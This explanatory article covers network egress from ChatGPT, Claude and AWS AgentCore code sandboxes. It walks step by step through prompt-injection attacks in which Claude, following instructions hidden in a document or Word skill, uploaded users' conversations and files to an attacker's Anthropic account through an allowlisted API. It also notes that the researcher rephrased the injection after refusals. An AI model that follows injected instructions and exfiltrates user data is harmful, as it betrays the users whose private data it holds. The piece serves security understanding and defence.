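# Network access from AI code-interpreter sandboxes and data theft through approved destinations

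## What is a code-interpreter sandbox, and how can data leave it?

A code interpreter is a feature that lets an AI assistant write and run code to answer a request. ChatGPT, Claude and other chat assistants use it for tasks that language models do poorly by generating text alone, such as adding up ten thousand rows or drawing a chart. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, usually a container or virtual machine, that limits which files, processes and network destinations the code can reach. Vendors isolate the code because usually nobody has reviewed it before it runs, and because an outsider may have influenced what the model wrote.

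Code in many of these sandboxes can still contact a few servers, for example to install a software package. Engineers call the network traffic that leaves a sandbox egress. Even if the vendor has approved every destination, a connection allowed for installing packages can also be used for exfiltration, which means moving data to someone who is not entitled to it.

### One request from upload to answer

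Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of monthly sales and asks for a chart. The assistant's servers first copy the file into a container. In OpenAI's developer version, documented in *Code Interpreter*, this happens automatically for any file in the model's input. The model then writes a short Python program. The surrounding software runs the program in the container and passes the printed output or error message back to the model, which can rewrite a failed program and try again until it works. The finished chart is an image file in the container. The model's reply cites the file, and the user sees the chart in the chat. The container expires after 20 minutes without use, and OpenAI discards its data.

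In *My review of Claude's new Code Interpreter* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison describes giving Claude an Excel file and a screenshot of a published chart, and asking it to recreate the chart in Python. The first attempt had jagged lines and overlapping text, and it took several more messages to get smooth curves. Claude ran the code in a container, a fairly ordinary Linux machine with 9 GB of memory, Python, Node.js and a command shell. Code running there can do most of what a program can do on any Linux computer, including opening network connections if network access is allowed.

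A small task needs no network access. For example, OpenAI gives developers a sample job that adds three numbers from a file with network access switched off. A program needs the network when it uses a library that the container lacks, or data that the user did not supply, such as today's exchange rates. According to Anthropic's help page *Create and edit files with Claude*, Claude can install packages, pull in live data and use web services when it has network access, but otherwise has only the packages that Anthropic preinstalled. By contrast, the Python environment for data analysis in ChatGPT cannot make external web requests, according to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, so the user has to upload outside data or connect a source first.

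### What private data the sandbox can hold

The sandbox may hold much more than the uploaded spreadsheet. Claude's computing environment can read the files in a user's projects. ChatGPT and Claude also offer connectors, which link the assistant to outside accounts such as Google Drive, and ChatGPT users can attach files from those accounts to an analysis.

Data that starts outside the sandbox can also leave through it, because the model can write anything it can read into a file there. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in *Claude Pirate*, an October 2025 disclosure. Claude retrieved one of the user's past conversations and saved it as a file in its sandbox, which then uploaded the file to an attacker's account through Anthropic's Files API.

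Credentials are a separate worry, mostly for companies that build their own assistants. Developers often give a program passwords and cloud keys through environment variables, which are settings that any code in the container can read. In *Sandbox security*, OpenAI warns developers that generated code can access the files, credentials and network available to its environment, and that storing a secret securely does not help if the software then injects it into that environment. A stolen cloud key may do more harm than a stolen spreadsheet because the thief can use it to get into other systems later.

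Anthropic notes that an attacker can extract only what Claude can reach in that conversation, through the user's prompt, project or active connections. That can still be a lot of data if the user has connected a mailbox and a company drive.

### How an outsider gets the code to run

The attacker in these cases has no access to the chat but can write content that the assistant will later read, such as a document or web page. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in that content, and the model follows them.

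OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a fairly harmless example. A user asks an assistant to research apartments that meet certain criteria, and one advertiser has added text to a listing telling AI systems to pick that apartment whatever the user prefers. If the trick works, the user gets a worse recommendation. The example has the three parties that *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) identifies in a typical injection: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that directs the agent without authority. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated early examples in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In one mock scenario, they hid an instruction in a comment in the source of a Wikipedia page about Albert Einstein. Ordinary visitors would never see the comment, but it led the model to search for a keyword, which delivered further instructions.

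Willison explains the weakness in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The vendor's instructions, the user's request and the document's text all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text it processes. The model cannot reliably determine whether to follow a sentence based on where it came from. In the spreadsheet example, the hidden instruction could be in a cell or in a supplier's report that the user uploaded with the spreadsheet.

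Following a bad instruction does not by itself leak anything. Willison's "lethal trifecta" names the three capabilities that together make theft possible:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate with the outside.

This kind of theft fails if any one of them is missing. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a similar scheme with two terms. The attacker needs a "source", which is a way to influence the system, and a "sink", which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party.

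A code interpreter with network access can easily have all three capabilities in normal use. The first two are hard to remove because people use the feature to analyse their own files and other people's documents, so much of the defence has to focus on the third. When Claude's sandbox first appeared, Willison contrasted it with ChatGPT's code interpreter, which had no internet access. That limited what an injected instruction could achieve, while Claude's limited access made the trifecta possible.

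### What happens when code contacts a server

Suppose the chart program needs a library, and the container tries to fetch it from pypi.org, the public index of Python packages. With no filter, the fetch takes four steps.

1. **Lookup.** The program has a hostname, but networks deliver traffic to numeric addresses. The container sends the name to a DNS resolver, a server that translates names into addresses. The resolver may in turn have to query a server that the domain's owner runs, which is why a lookup can itself carry data out (DNS tunneling).
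2. **Connection.** The container opens a connection to that address, on a numbered port that identifies the type of service.
3. **Encryption.** The two ends set up TLS, the encryption behind "https". From here on, someone watching the line cannot read what passes.
4. **Request.** Inside the encrypted channel the program sends a method (GET to fetch something, POST to submit something), a path that identifies the page or function it wants, and often a credential such as an API key, which tells the server whose account to use. It may also send a body, for instance a file.

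A sandbox that is only allowed to fetch things can still leak at least a little data. *Flowsh* (2026) presents a command shell for AI agents that tracks where data has come from. The shell counts every request as an outward flow, including GET requests, because a server can store whatever it finds in the web address.

Vendors usually limit these contacts with a domain allowlist, a list of the only hostnames the sandbox may contact. An egress proxy, a server through which all outbound sandbox traffic must pass, enforces the list. With a typical proxy, the program connects to the proxy instead of directly to pypi.org and requests the host it wants. If that hostname is on the list, the proxy looks up the address, opens the connection and relays the encrypted traffic. Otherwise, it sends back a refusal. The proxy therefore checks the hostname before the program makes the request in step 4. If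 the sandbox also lets the container query a DNS resolver itself, the proxy doesn't control step 1.

In Claude's container, Willison found that requests to sites outside the approved list failed with error 403, "forbidden", while installing a Python package worked. The container's settings directed web traffic to a proxy, and Anthropic's published list at the time included package registries, github.com and the company's own api.anthropic.com.

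A proxy that only relays encrypted traffic cannot read a request's path, credential or body. To check those, it has to decrypt the traffic, examine it and encrypt it again before passing it on, which is called TLS inspection. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) reports the same limit in a system that examines the requests an agent's programs make to the operating system. For a new connection, those requests reveal only an address and a port, so the system needed an added proxy to get the domain, the method and the full web address.

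### Isolating the computation and isolating the network

In practice, a sandbox combines at least two barriers with different jobs, though people often speak of it as one. *Sandboxing and AI* (Kingscote, 2026) lists compute isolation and the network boundary as separate layers.

Isolating computation keeps the code away from the host machine and from other customers, and vendors do it in several ways. A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026), a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. gVisor, which Anthropic uses for code in claude.ai, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host's kernel. It intercepts the program's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and handles them in its own code. MicroVMs such as Firecracker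 go further by giving each job a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

None of these determines where a permitted network connection may go. Network isolation does, through routing rules, DNS settings and the egress proxy.

*Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (Red Hat, 2026) describes a test of the same coding agent in three setups: a microVM without filtering of outbound traffic, an ordinary container behind an egress proxy, and both protections together. Red Hat's engineers ran two attacks on each. In the first, a command read the environment variables and posted them to a listening server. The microVM alone let the data out, because the command was a normal network operation that did not require escaping the machine. The proxy blocked the same command. The second attack exploited a kernel flaw. The microVM contained it, but the container behind the proxy let the damage spread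 to another container. Only the setup with both protections stopped both attacks.

In the test, Red Hat's proxy allowed only one destination, the server that ran the model, and the attacker's server was elsewhere. The result therefore shows that an allowlist stops data from going to a host that is not on it. It does not show what happens when the attacker can receive data at an approved host. *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a case at Anthropic, in which data leaked from Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent, through an approved domain even though "the sandbox worked perfectly". Across Anthropic's products, gVisor and the virtual machines held up, but the allowlist proxy that the company had built itself failed.

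Anthropic explains on its Cowork help page that isolation protects the computer and network from the code Claude runs, but does not change what Claude can read or do through the access the user has granted. The sandbox's network setting does not cover connectors, which can still communicate with the services behind them when egress is switched off.

### Why approval of a tool call does not cover the traffic

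In some products, a user or a monitoring program must approve each tool call, a structured request from the model to the surrounding software such as "run this code". This check comes too early to control network traffic from a sandbox, because it covers the call as written, before the code starts. Once the code is running, it opens its own connections, with no further tool call to approve. Even a legitimate package installation works this way, since one short command can set off a series of downloads.

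*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) describes what each checkpoint can observe. If the model sends a web request through a dedicated tool, a guard on tool calls can check the name of the service and the content of the message. If the model runs a shell command, the guard can check only the text of the command, and the sandbox handles the resulting connection at the network boundary. A script can therefore hide an upload that would be obvious in a tool call. The paper presents this as a description of the design, not as an experimental finding.

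Joos and Pradel demonstrated the same problem by giving a coding agent a malicious tool that claimed to check whether a software patch was well formed. The tool did check the patch, but it also silently deleted a system file that holds password data. The record of the prompt, the tool calls and their outputs contained only the expected result, and two monitors that judge from such information let the call through. A third avoided the damage only because it refused 31 of 39 harmless calls, so the agent never reached the malicious one. A tool could open a network connection just as quietly. Across 340 attacks of several kinds, 99.41% succeeded against an unsupervised agent, compared with 10.59% when AgentBouncer judged the individual system and network requests.

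Someone who reads every line before approving it might notice an upload in a simple script, but the code may also load a package or run a file already in the container, and the call doesn't show the contents of either. To cover this traffic, a control has to apply to the running processes. The sandbox that Anthropic introduced for its coding agent, Claude Code, with *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) works this way. Its restrictions extend to any script or subprocess that a command starts, and network traffic can leave only through a proxy. Whether data can escape then depends on which destinations the proxy allows and how much of each request it checks.

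## What can the code reach in ChatGPT, Claude and AWS AgentCore?

In late 2026, code that ChatGPT runs in an ordinary chat cannot contact the internet, while code in ChatGPT Work, another mode of the same product, can apparently reach any site by default. On Claude's personal plans, code can reach only a short list of approved hosts. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) product for companies that build their own agents, lets developers choose among three network modes. Vendors have often changed these arrangements, sometimes without an announcement, so any description of them may be wrong within a few months.

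### Ordinary ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI launched Code Interpreter in 2023, and its code still had no internet access when Willison reviewed Claude's new container in September 2025. An undated blog post, *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, reports that DNS lookups failed, as did requests to IP addresses, which need no lookup.

By January 2026, ChatGPT's block on network access from its container had a partial exception for package installers. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, found that pip and npm, the standard installers for Python and JavaScript packages, worked even in a free account, although code in the container still couldn't make outbound requests.

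The trick is in where the installer looks. Normally pip asks pypi.org for packages, but an environment variable can give it a different address. OpenAI had set that variable, along with similar ones for npm and for uv (another Python installer), to the address of a package mirror on its internal network. An installation then goes as follows:

1. The model runs the usual install command.
2. The installer reads the variable and asks OpenAI's mirror for the package, using a login named "reader" that is part of the address.
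3. The mirror, which sits outside the container, supplies a copy of the public package.
4. The installer unpacks the copy, and the model's code can use it.

The variables only set the address the installer uses. A separate network restriction stops the code from connecting anywhere else, so a program that ignored the variables and tried pypi.org directly would fail. One setting Willison found labelled the network "caas_packages_only". Others gave mirror addresses for Go, Java, Rust and Docker. Neither Rust nor Docker was installed, so OpenAI may have been planning more package routes.

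OpenAI had also added a tool, container.download, that saves a file from the web into the container. The model calls this tool instead of writing code that opens a connection. When Willison used it to fetch a file from a server that logged requests, the request came from a Microsoft Azure address and carried the label "ChatGPT-User".

Like any GET request, a download could leak data if the model were able to put a user's secret into the web address. The tool therefore accepts only addresses already viewed in the conversation. When Willison asked ChatGPT to assemble a new address, the tool rejected it and returned an error with instructions to open it first with web.run, ChatGPT's browsing tool.

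That makes the browsing tool part of the defence, because opening an address there makes it eligible for download. Willison got a short invented query string (the part of a web address that carries extra values) through the browsing tool, but a filter blocked a longer one containing an earlier prompt. He thought the arrangement was safe but wondered whether it would hold against a seasoned security researcher, and his few attempts aren't enough to establish that.

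*Understanding ChatGPT Work* (Willison, 2026) reported on 30 August 2026 that package installs no longer seemed to work in ordinary chats, and that the container's proxy blocked access to packages, websites and APIs. Willison had found no documentation for the feature when it arrived, and complained about the lack of a changelog after it disappeared. OpenAI's help page on data analysis, updated around late July 2026, doesn't make clear whether package installs still work. It rules out external web requests, but code couldn't make those in January either, when the mirror was working.

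ChatGPT still seems able to download files for data analysis. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page updated around 1 December 2026, describes an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data. The setting blocks these downloads, which implies that ChatGPT otherwise allows them. It also limits browsing to cached pages and stops users from approving network access for code in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing panel for documents and programs.

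Users with eligible personal accounts can turn on Lockdown Mode themselves and turn it off for a single chat. In managed workspaces, administrators assign it through roles. Administrators in ChatGPT Enterprise separately control whether code in Canvas can run and what network access it has by default, according to OpenAI's *Feature controls and integrations with your tools*.

### ChatGPT Work

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer tasks, on 9 July 2026. As of August, it required a subscription of at least $20 a month. One version runs on the user's computer and another in OpenAI's cloud. Willison found that code in the cloud version can copy a repository from GitHub, install the packages it depends on, and then use them to contact the rest of the web. Work also has a full Chrome browser that can load sites and fill out forms.

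The cloud version can be restricted to a list of allowed domains, but Willison wrote that the default "appears to be open to all". That is one user's observation, not a documented guarantee. Chico State's *ChatGPT Work*, a September 2026 support page from a California university, confirms that the code has internet access but doesn't list which sites it can reach by default.

Work also gives the code access to more files. Each ordinary chat gets a fresh filesystem that no other chat can read, but Work sessions share a persistent one, and Willison's contained 171 folders. If the model follows a malicious instruction in one session, its code could therefore read files from earlier sessions and, under the open default, send them almost anywhere.

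Companies can prevent employees from starting cloud tasks in Work by giving them access only to "Work Local". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise admin quickstart* advises administrators to check access to "Work Cloud" and "Work Local" for the default role and every custom role before inviting employees. Chico State enables Work on request, usually with automatic approval, but prohibits using it with Level 1 or Level 2 data, the university's protected categories. Lockdown Mode may not restrict Work. OpenAI doesn't list Work among the features the mode restricts, and the mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, the company's coding agent.

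OpenAI offers developers tighter control through its API. An organization sets a domain allowlist for its hosted containers, and each request can narrow that list. A request that names a domain outside the list fails. OpenAI warns developers to allow only domains that they trust and that attackers cannot use to receive stolen data. Claude's list shows that the second condition is much harder to meet.

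### Claude's approved domains

In October 2024 Anthropic released its first tool for running code in Claude, the "analysis tool". Claude wrote JavaScript, which ran in the user's browser rather than in a server-side container. On 9 September 2025 Anthropic introduced the container that Claude uses now, at first as a preview for the Max, Team and Enterprise plans. Switching on the new tool switched off the old one.

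At launch the new container's allowlist had 11 hostnames. Anthropic's current help page, as of late 2026, lists 16:

- **Anthropic:** api.anthropic.com, statsig.anthropic.com
- **Source code:** github.com
- **JavaScript packages:** registry.npmjs.org, npmjs.com, npmjs.org, yarnpkg.com, registry.yarnpkg.com
- **Python packages:** pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org, pythonhosted.org
- **Rust packages:** crates.io, index.crates.io, static.crates.io
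- **Ubuntu packages:** archive.ubuntu.com, security.ubuntu.com

The five Rust and Ubuntu entries were added after launch. In January 2026, ChatGPT's installers could reach a single mirror that OpenAI ran, while Claude's go through a proxy to the public registries themselves.

The list also includes GitHub and Anthropic's own API, which aren't package registries. People install software from GitHub, but anyone can open an account there and publish files. At launch, Willison guessed that this was why Anthropic still warned about data leaks after restricting the network so heavily.

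In October 2025 Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, quoted the documented default for Claude's network access as "package managers only", and the list behind it began with api.anthropic.com. A user could reasonably have taken the name to mean that code could only fetch packages, but Rehberger's demonstration used the API entry to send a user's data to another account. Anthropic has since changed the proxy for Cowork to accept only the session's own token, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork*. A hostname on an allowlist therefore doesn't show everything a proxy checks.

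### Claude's network settings and defaults

Owners of Team and Enterprise organizations can choose among four settings:

- **No network egress.** Code can use only the packages that Anthropic has preinstalled.
- **Package managers only.** Code can reach the approved package sources.
- **Package managers and specific domains.** The owner adds hosts one by one, for example a company data service.
- **All domains.** Code can reach the whole internet except the sites on Anthropic's legal blocklist. Anthropic calls this the riskiest option.

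As of late 2026, network access is on by default for the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans so that Claude can install packages from approved sources. Users on these plans can switch it off. It is off by default for Enterprise organizations, and only an owner can turn it on.

Anthropic's help page gives two conflicting defaults for Team plans. According to one passage, code has no network access by default. According to the setup instructions and the list of settings, the default is access to package managers only, an option that also includes GitHub and possibly Anthropic's API. Code would have no direct route out under the first default. A Team owner can be sure which one applies only by checking the organization's settings.

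The network setting does not cover connectors, web search or web fetch, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. Web fetch runs on Anthropic's servers and retrieves only pages from search results or addresses the user has shared, similar to the rule for ChatGPT's download tool. Owners can turn off web search separately. Changing the network setting doesn't affect Cowork sessions already in progress, so an owner who blocks access has to make sure that people start new ones.

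As of October 2026, Anthropic was gradually merging Cowork with ordinary chat on Pro and Max plans, while most Team and Enterprise organizations still had them as separate options. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that a Cowork cloud session uses the same network setting as chat. The egress proxy sits outside the sandbox, where the code can't reconfigure or bypass it. The sandbox also can't reach private network addresses or Anthropic's internal systems, so allowing a few public hosts doesn't expose a company's internal network.

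### AgentCore's three modes

AgentCore, which AWS made generally available in October 2025, is a set of tools that companies use to build their own agents. A developer therefore decides what the code can reach, and the person chatting with the finished agent may never see the setting. According to AWS's *CodeInterpreterNetworkConfiguration*, a developer who creates a custom code interpreter must choose a network mode. The developer also assigns an execution role, which determines which of the company's AWS resources the code can use.

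AWS's *Resource management* documents three modes:

- **Public mode** gives access to the public internet.
- **Sandbox mode** gives limited access to AWS services, including Amazon S3, the company's file-storage service.
- **VPC mode** connects the code to a virtual private cloud, the customer's own private network within AWS, where it can reach internal databases and services.

AWS also supplies a ready-made interpreter with the most restrictive default options. Custom interpreters have no such default. The console instructions in AWS's *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* list both sandbox and public modes, but the sample commands and code all select public. A developer who copies them without changing that setting gives the agent's code full internet access.

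AWS originally promised that sandbox mode would provide "complete isolation with no external access", according to Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks. In November 2025 Unit 42 reported to AWS that code in this mode could look up outside domain names through DNS, which is enough to get data out. AWS then revised its guide to say that sandbox mode could reach S3 and perform DNS resolution. The current wording mentions S3 but not DNS.

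Tests from 2026 fit that last revision. For *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gebala (2026) ran the same script in all three modes on 26 April. In sandbox mode, lookups for google.com and github.com failed. The names of four AWS services resolved, but the code could connect only to S3. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* also found outside lookups blocked, but it reports that only S3 names resolve.

S3 remains reachable by design. AWS documents it as a way to move data in and out, and confirmed to Unit 42 that its own service code uses S3 to upload logs from these environments. But S3 stores many customers' files, in areas called buckets, and Sonrai found that code in sandbox mode could read from and write to buckets belonging to another organization. If a bucket was public, the code didn't even need an execution role. Sonrai describes this as intended behaviour, not a flaw in the service. Still, although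 sandbox mode blocks almost everything else, it leaves open a service where an attacker can also have an account.

In public mode, every lookup and connection that Gebala tried succeeded. In VPC mode, what the code can reach depends on the customer's network. AWS gives the code a private address, so the code can reach the internet only if the customer adds a route through a NAT gateway, which lets machines with private addresses make outbound connections. Gebala's test network had no such route, and connections to outside sites timed out. The code could still look up google.com, because the standard AWS resolver answers queries for any hostname. Adding a DNS firewall, which restricts the names that code can look up, stopped this. Gebala tested only one account in one region, Frankfurt, but the lookup result follows from how the resolver normally works.

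AWS recommends VPC mode to customers who need complete isolation. Its automatic compliance rule, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails any custom interpreter in public or sandbox mode. The rule doesn't cover the built-in interpreter, which Gebala found was also missing from the list that AWS's API returns. A company could therefore audit all its custom interpreters and overlook an agent that uses the built-in one.

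### The products side by side

The table gives the latest documented or tested state of each product in 2026. "Vendor API" means the vendor's own online services, which matter because outsiders can also have accounts there.

| Product | Default | Package route | Vendor API reachable from code | DNS | Who can change the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary chat (August) | No outbound requests | None; internal mirror in January | No | Lookups failed in an undated test | OpenAI; users or administrators can add Lockdown Mode |
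| ChatGPT Work, cloud (August) | Apparently all sites | Direct from the internet | Yes, if the default is fully open | Not specified | Domain list available; Enterprise administrators control access to the mode |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max and Ultra (late 2026) | Approved domains | Public registries, through a proxy | api.anthropic.com is on the list | Not specified | The user |
| Claude Team (late 2026) | Off, or package managers only; Anthropic gives both | As above, when on | As above, when on | Not specified | Organization owner |
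| Claude Enterprise (late 2026) | Off | As above, when on | As above, when on | Not specified | Organization owner |
| AgentCore, sandbox mode (April) | Developer must choose a mode | No public registries | S3 only | Outside names blocked | Developer |
| AgentCore, public mode (April) | Developer must choose a mode | Direct from the internet | Yes | Open | Developer |
| AgentCore, VPC mode (April) | Developer must choose a mode | Depends on the customer's network | Depends on the customer's network | Outside names resolve unless the customer adds a DNS firewall | Developer and the customer's network administrators |

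## How did Claude upload users' data to an attacker's account?

In October 2025, Johann Rehberger made Claude upload one of a user's past conversations to another person's Anthropic account. The upload went to api.anthropic.com, which Claude's default network setting allowed. The attacker supplied the API key, which determined which account received the file. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, from January 2026, describes the same route in Claude Cowork, where it exposed files on the user's computer. Anthropic later closed the route in Cowork's virtual machine, but its public statements don't make clear whether it did the same for claude.ai.

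### From a document to the attacker's account

Rehberger explains on Embrace The Red that Anthropic's API stood out on the list of approved hosts because an attacker can have an account there too. He first wondered whether a victim's Claude could send messages to that account, then found that the Files API would serve an attacker better because it accepts entire files. Attacks on chat assistants often get data out by putting it in the web address of a link that the assistant displays, and an address can hold much less than a file.

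The demonstration went as follows:

1. **Preparation.** The attacker opens an Anthropic account, creates an API key, and puts the key in a document along with instructions for Claude.
2. **Injection.** The target gives Claude the document and asks for a summary. Claude reads the attacker's instructions with the rest of the text and follows them.
3. **Collection.** Claude searches the user's past chats, which Anthropic had only recently made possible, and retrieves the latest conversation.
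4. **Staging.** Claude saves the conversation as a file in the sandbox, where code can read it.
5. **Upload.** Claude runs a short Python program that sends the file to the Files API with the attacker's key. The connection succeeds because the host is on the approved list.
6. **Retrieval.** The attacker refreshes the file list in Anthropic's web console, finds the new file and uses it in a chat.

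The user asked only for a summary and didn't have to upload anything private. The stolen text came from an earlier conversation unrelated to the document.

The document didn't need to contain malicious software, because Claude wrote and ran the code itself, using features that Anthropic had built for ordinary work. Rehberger notes that the instructions could equally come from an outside tool connected to Claude.

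The attack needed network access, which Anthropic had switched on by default for certain plans, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. With network access off, Claude could still have followed the instructions as far as writing the file, but the program in step 5 would have had no connection.

### Why the key decides who receives the file

Anthropic requires every request to include an API key, which identifies the account. Each key belongs to a workspace, a division of a customer's account with its own files. The body of an upload request contains only the file, so the key determines which workspace receives it, no matter who sends the request.

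In Rehberger's attack, the user was signed in to claude.ai with their own account, which gave Claude access to their past chats. The code in the sandbox used an API key from the attacker's account. The network filter checked that the hostname was on the approved list, and the API checked that the key was valid, but nothing on the route compared the two accounts.

The API also had no obvious way to recognize the upload as theft. Anthropic later wrote of Cowork that its servers can't distinguish the product's requests from those of any other API client. Developers routinely upload files with their own keys, and this upload looked the same.

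Keeping the user's credentials out of the sandbox would not have prevented the theft, because the attacker brought in their own key. Keeping them out is still a good precaution against code that steals passwords and cloud keys, and Anthropic does so in Cowork.

Once the file is in the attacker's account, the victim can do little about it. According to Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Files API*, any key with access to a workspace can use every file in it, while a request from elsewhere gets a "not found" error. The file remains until someone in that workspace deletes it or it reaches an expiry date set at upload. Anthropic offers organizations a log that records file uploads, but each organization's log covers its own activity. The upload took place under the attacker's account, so the victim's employer would presumably find no trace of it in its own log.

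Rehberger writes that the attacker can retrieve the file through the API, but according to Anthropic's documentation, customers can download only files that Claude's tools created, not files they uploaded themselves. This restriction gives the victim little protection, because a customer can refer to an uploaded file in a message to Claude and ask what it contains. Anthropic's sample request is for a summary. In Rehberger's demonstration, the attacker read the stolen conversation by using the file in a chat.

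### How much data one upload can carry

Rehberger puts the limit at 30 MB per file, citing the Files API documentation. However, Anthropic's documentation from the API's beta period gives a maximum of 500 MB, as does the current version. Anthropic sets a 30 MB limit for files that people upload to or download from Claude's chat product, and Rehberger may have taken the number from there.

The difference hardly matters for stolen conversations, because a 30 MB plain text file can hold around five million English words, far more than most people's chat history. The lower limit could matter for scanned documents or a large database, but Rehberger points out that an attacker can upload several files. The API accepted about 100 file requests a minute during the beta, so a cap on file size would slow down a large theft but not prevent it.

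### How reliably it worked

The attack worked on Rehberger's first try, but he hadn't recorded it. When he tried to repeat it, Claude refused for some time. A plain-text API key in a document seemed especially likely to trigger a refusal. Rehberger tried several changes that didn't work reliably before one succeeded, and he then recorded the whole attack on video. He did not publish the exact text, to protect users.

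Rehberger doesn't say how often his attempts succeeded, but his account shows that Claude's refusals were an obstacle, at least to the versions he tried in October 2025. However, an attacker can test a document privately until it works, as he did, and then send only that version to a target. The failed attempts wouldn't alert the target, because they would happen in the attacker's own chats.

The prompt injection that worked in October 2025 may well fail against Anthropic's current models. The network route was a separate problem, and it would stay open to the next successful injection until Anthropic changed what the sandbox could send to the API.

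### How Anthropic handled the report

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a service that companies use to receive reports of security flaws. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it considered the problem a model safety issue.

Rehberger disagreed and published his findings. He wrote that safety protects against accidents and security against adversaries, and he regarded the default network configuration as a security vulnerability because it let an attacker take private information.

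The label matters because it affects the choice of fix. Calling the problem a safety issue suggests training Claude to recognise and refuse such instructions, while calling it a security vulnerability suggests changing the sandbox so that the upload fails even when Claude follows them. Rehberger proposed a sandbox change that would let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic's first answer had some basis, because nothing leaves the sandbox unless the model follows a bad instruction. The company had already warned customers on its help page that someone could trick Claude into sending information to malicious third parties, and recommended watching Claude and stopping it if it used data unexpectedly. According to Techzine's *Vulnerability in Claude enables data leak via prompt*, Anthropic confirmed that it knew of the risk and again told users to be vigilant.

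But a general warning about leaks doesn't tell customers that the "package managers only" setting allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic described that setting as a balance between functionality and security.

On 30 October, Anthropic reversed its decision. It told Rehberger that data exfiltration vulnerabilities of this kind were in scope and that it had wrongly closed his report because of a "process hiccup". Rehberger added the correction to his post, but Anthropic didn't announce a fix in it. SecurityWeek emailed the company to ask whether it planned one, but the outlet's article doesn't give an answer.

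### The same route in Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview on 12 January 2026, and Willison (2026) published first impressions of it the same day. Cowork is an agent for everyday office work, meant for people who don't program. The user connects a folder on their computer, and Claude can then read and change the files in it by running code in a virtual machine. PromptArmor published its demonstration on 14 January, more than eleven weeks after Rehberger's report.

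In the scenario, the user had connected a folder of confidential real estate files, including property appraisals and loan estimates. The user then uploaded a "skill", a set of written instructions for Claude on how to do a certain kind of task. People share skills online, so someone could plausibly download one for analysing property documents.

A skill is normally a Markdown file, which is plain text with simple formatting marks. This one was a Word document that looked like Markdown someone had opened and saved in Word. Unlike plain text, Word documents can hide text through formatting, and PromptArmor used this to make the malicious instructions practically invisible on the page while Claude could still read them. Someone who opened the skill to check it first would probably have seen nothing wrong.

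The user asked Cowork to analyse the folder with the new skill. Claude opened the Word document and followed the hidden instructions to send the largest available file to the Files API, using a key included in the instructions. With a single command, Claude uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's account. The attacker could then ask Claude about the document, which contained financial figures and personal details, including partial Social Security numbers.

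Cowork never prompted the user to approve any of this. The screen showed that Claude was running a command, and a user who expanded that line could see the whole request. But to recognise the theft, the user would have had to expand the line in time, understand a shell command and realise that the key belonged to someone else. The address also looked reassuring because it was Anthropic's own.

The lack of an approval step fits Anthropic's design for the product. In its account of Cowork's security, Anthropic argues that office workers shouldn't have to judge shell commands, and that a product for them needs a fixed boundary that is always on. That is a sensible reason to avoid constant permission requests, but without them, users have no chance to refuse when the boundary lets something through, as it did here.

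Cowork also put files on the user's computer at risk. PromptArmor's attack took a file from a folder the user had connected so that Claude could work on it, whereas the conversation stolen in Rehberger's attack was already on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic had advised people not to give Cowork access to sensitive local files. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to use Cowork to organize their desktops, where many keep such files. It decided to publish because Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and left users to deal with it.

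### Results with Haiku and Opus 4.5

PromptArmor ran the real estate attack against Claude Haiku, a small model that might have been easier to fool than a stronger one. PromptArmor also tested Claude Opus 4.5, which it describes as more resistant to injection, in a different scenario. A user who was developing an AI tool uploaded a malicious integration guide, a document that explains how to connect one piece of software to another. Opus 4.5 then sent customer records to the attacker's account through the same upload function.

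Opus 4.5's compliance shows that the attack can work on more than just weak models. The results don't show which of the two models is more vulnerable, because PromptArmor reports each in a separate scenario and doesn't say how many attempts either needed. Opus 4.5 may have complied at once or only after many refusals.

Rehberger and PromptArmor therefore showed that the route worked from start to finish in two products that Anthropic had already released. A single successful run is enough to show this, but not to estimate how many people who opened such a document would lose data, which neither demonstration measured.

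Both attacks were also staged, and neither Rehberger nor PromptArmor reports that criminals have used the method. In its account of the Cowork flaw, Anthropic mentions only a disclosure by an outside party. This lack of reports is weak evidence that no real thefts took place, because an upload with a valid key is hard to notice. Anthropic makes a similar point about attacks that arrive through a tool's output, which leave only a successful, authorized API call in the log.

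### Did Anthropic fix claude.ai as well as Cowork?

Anthropic acknowledged the risk within days of the Cowork report and was updating Cowork's virtual machine, Apostol (2026) reported on 16 January in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

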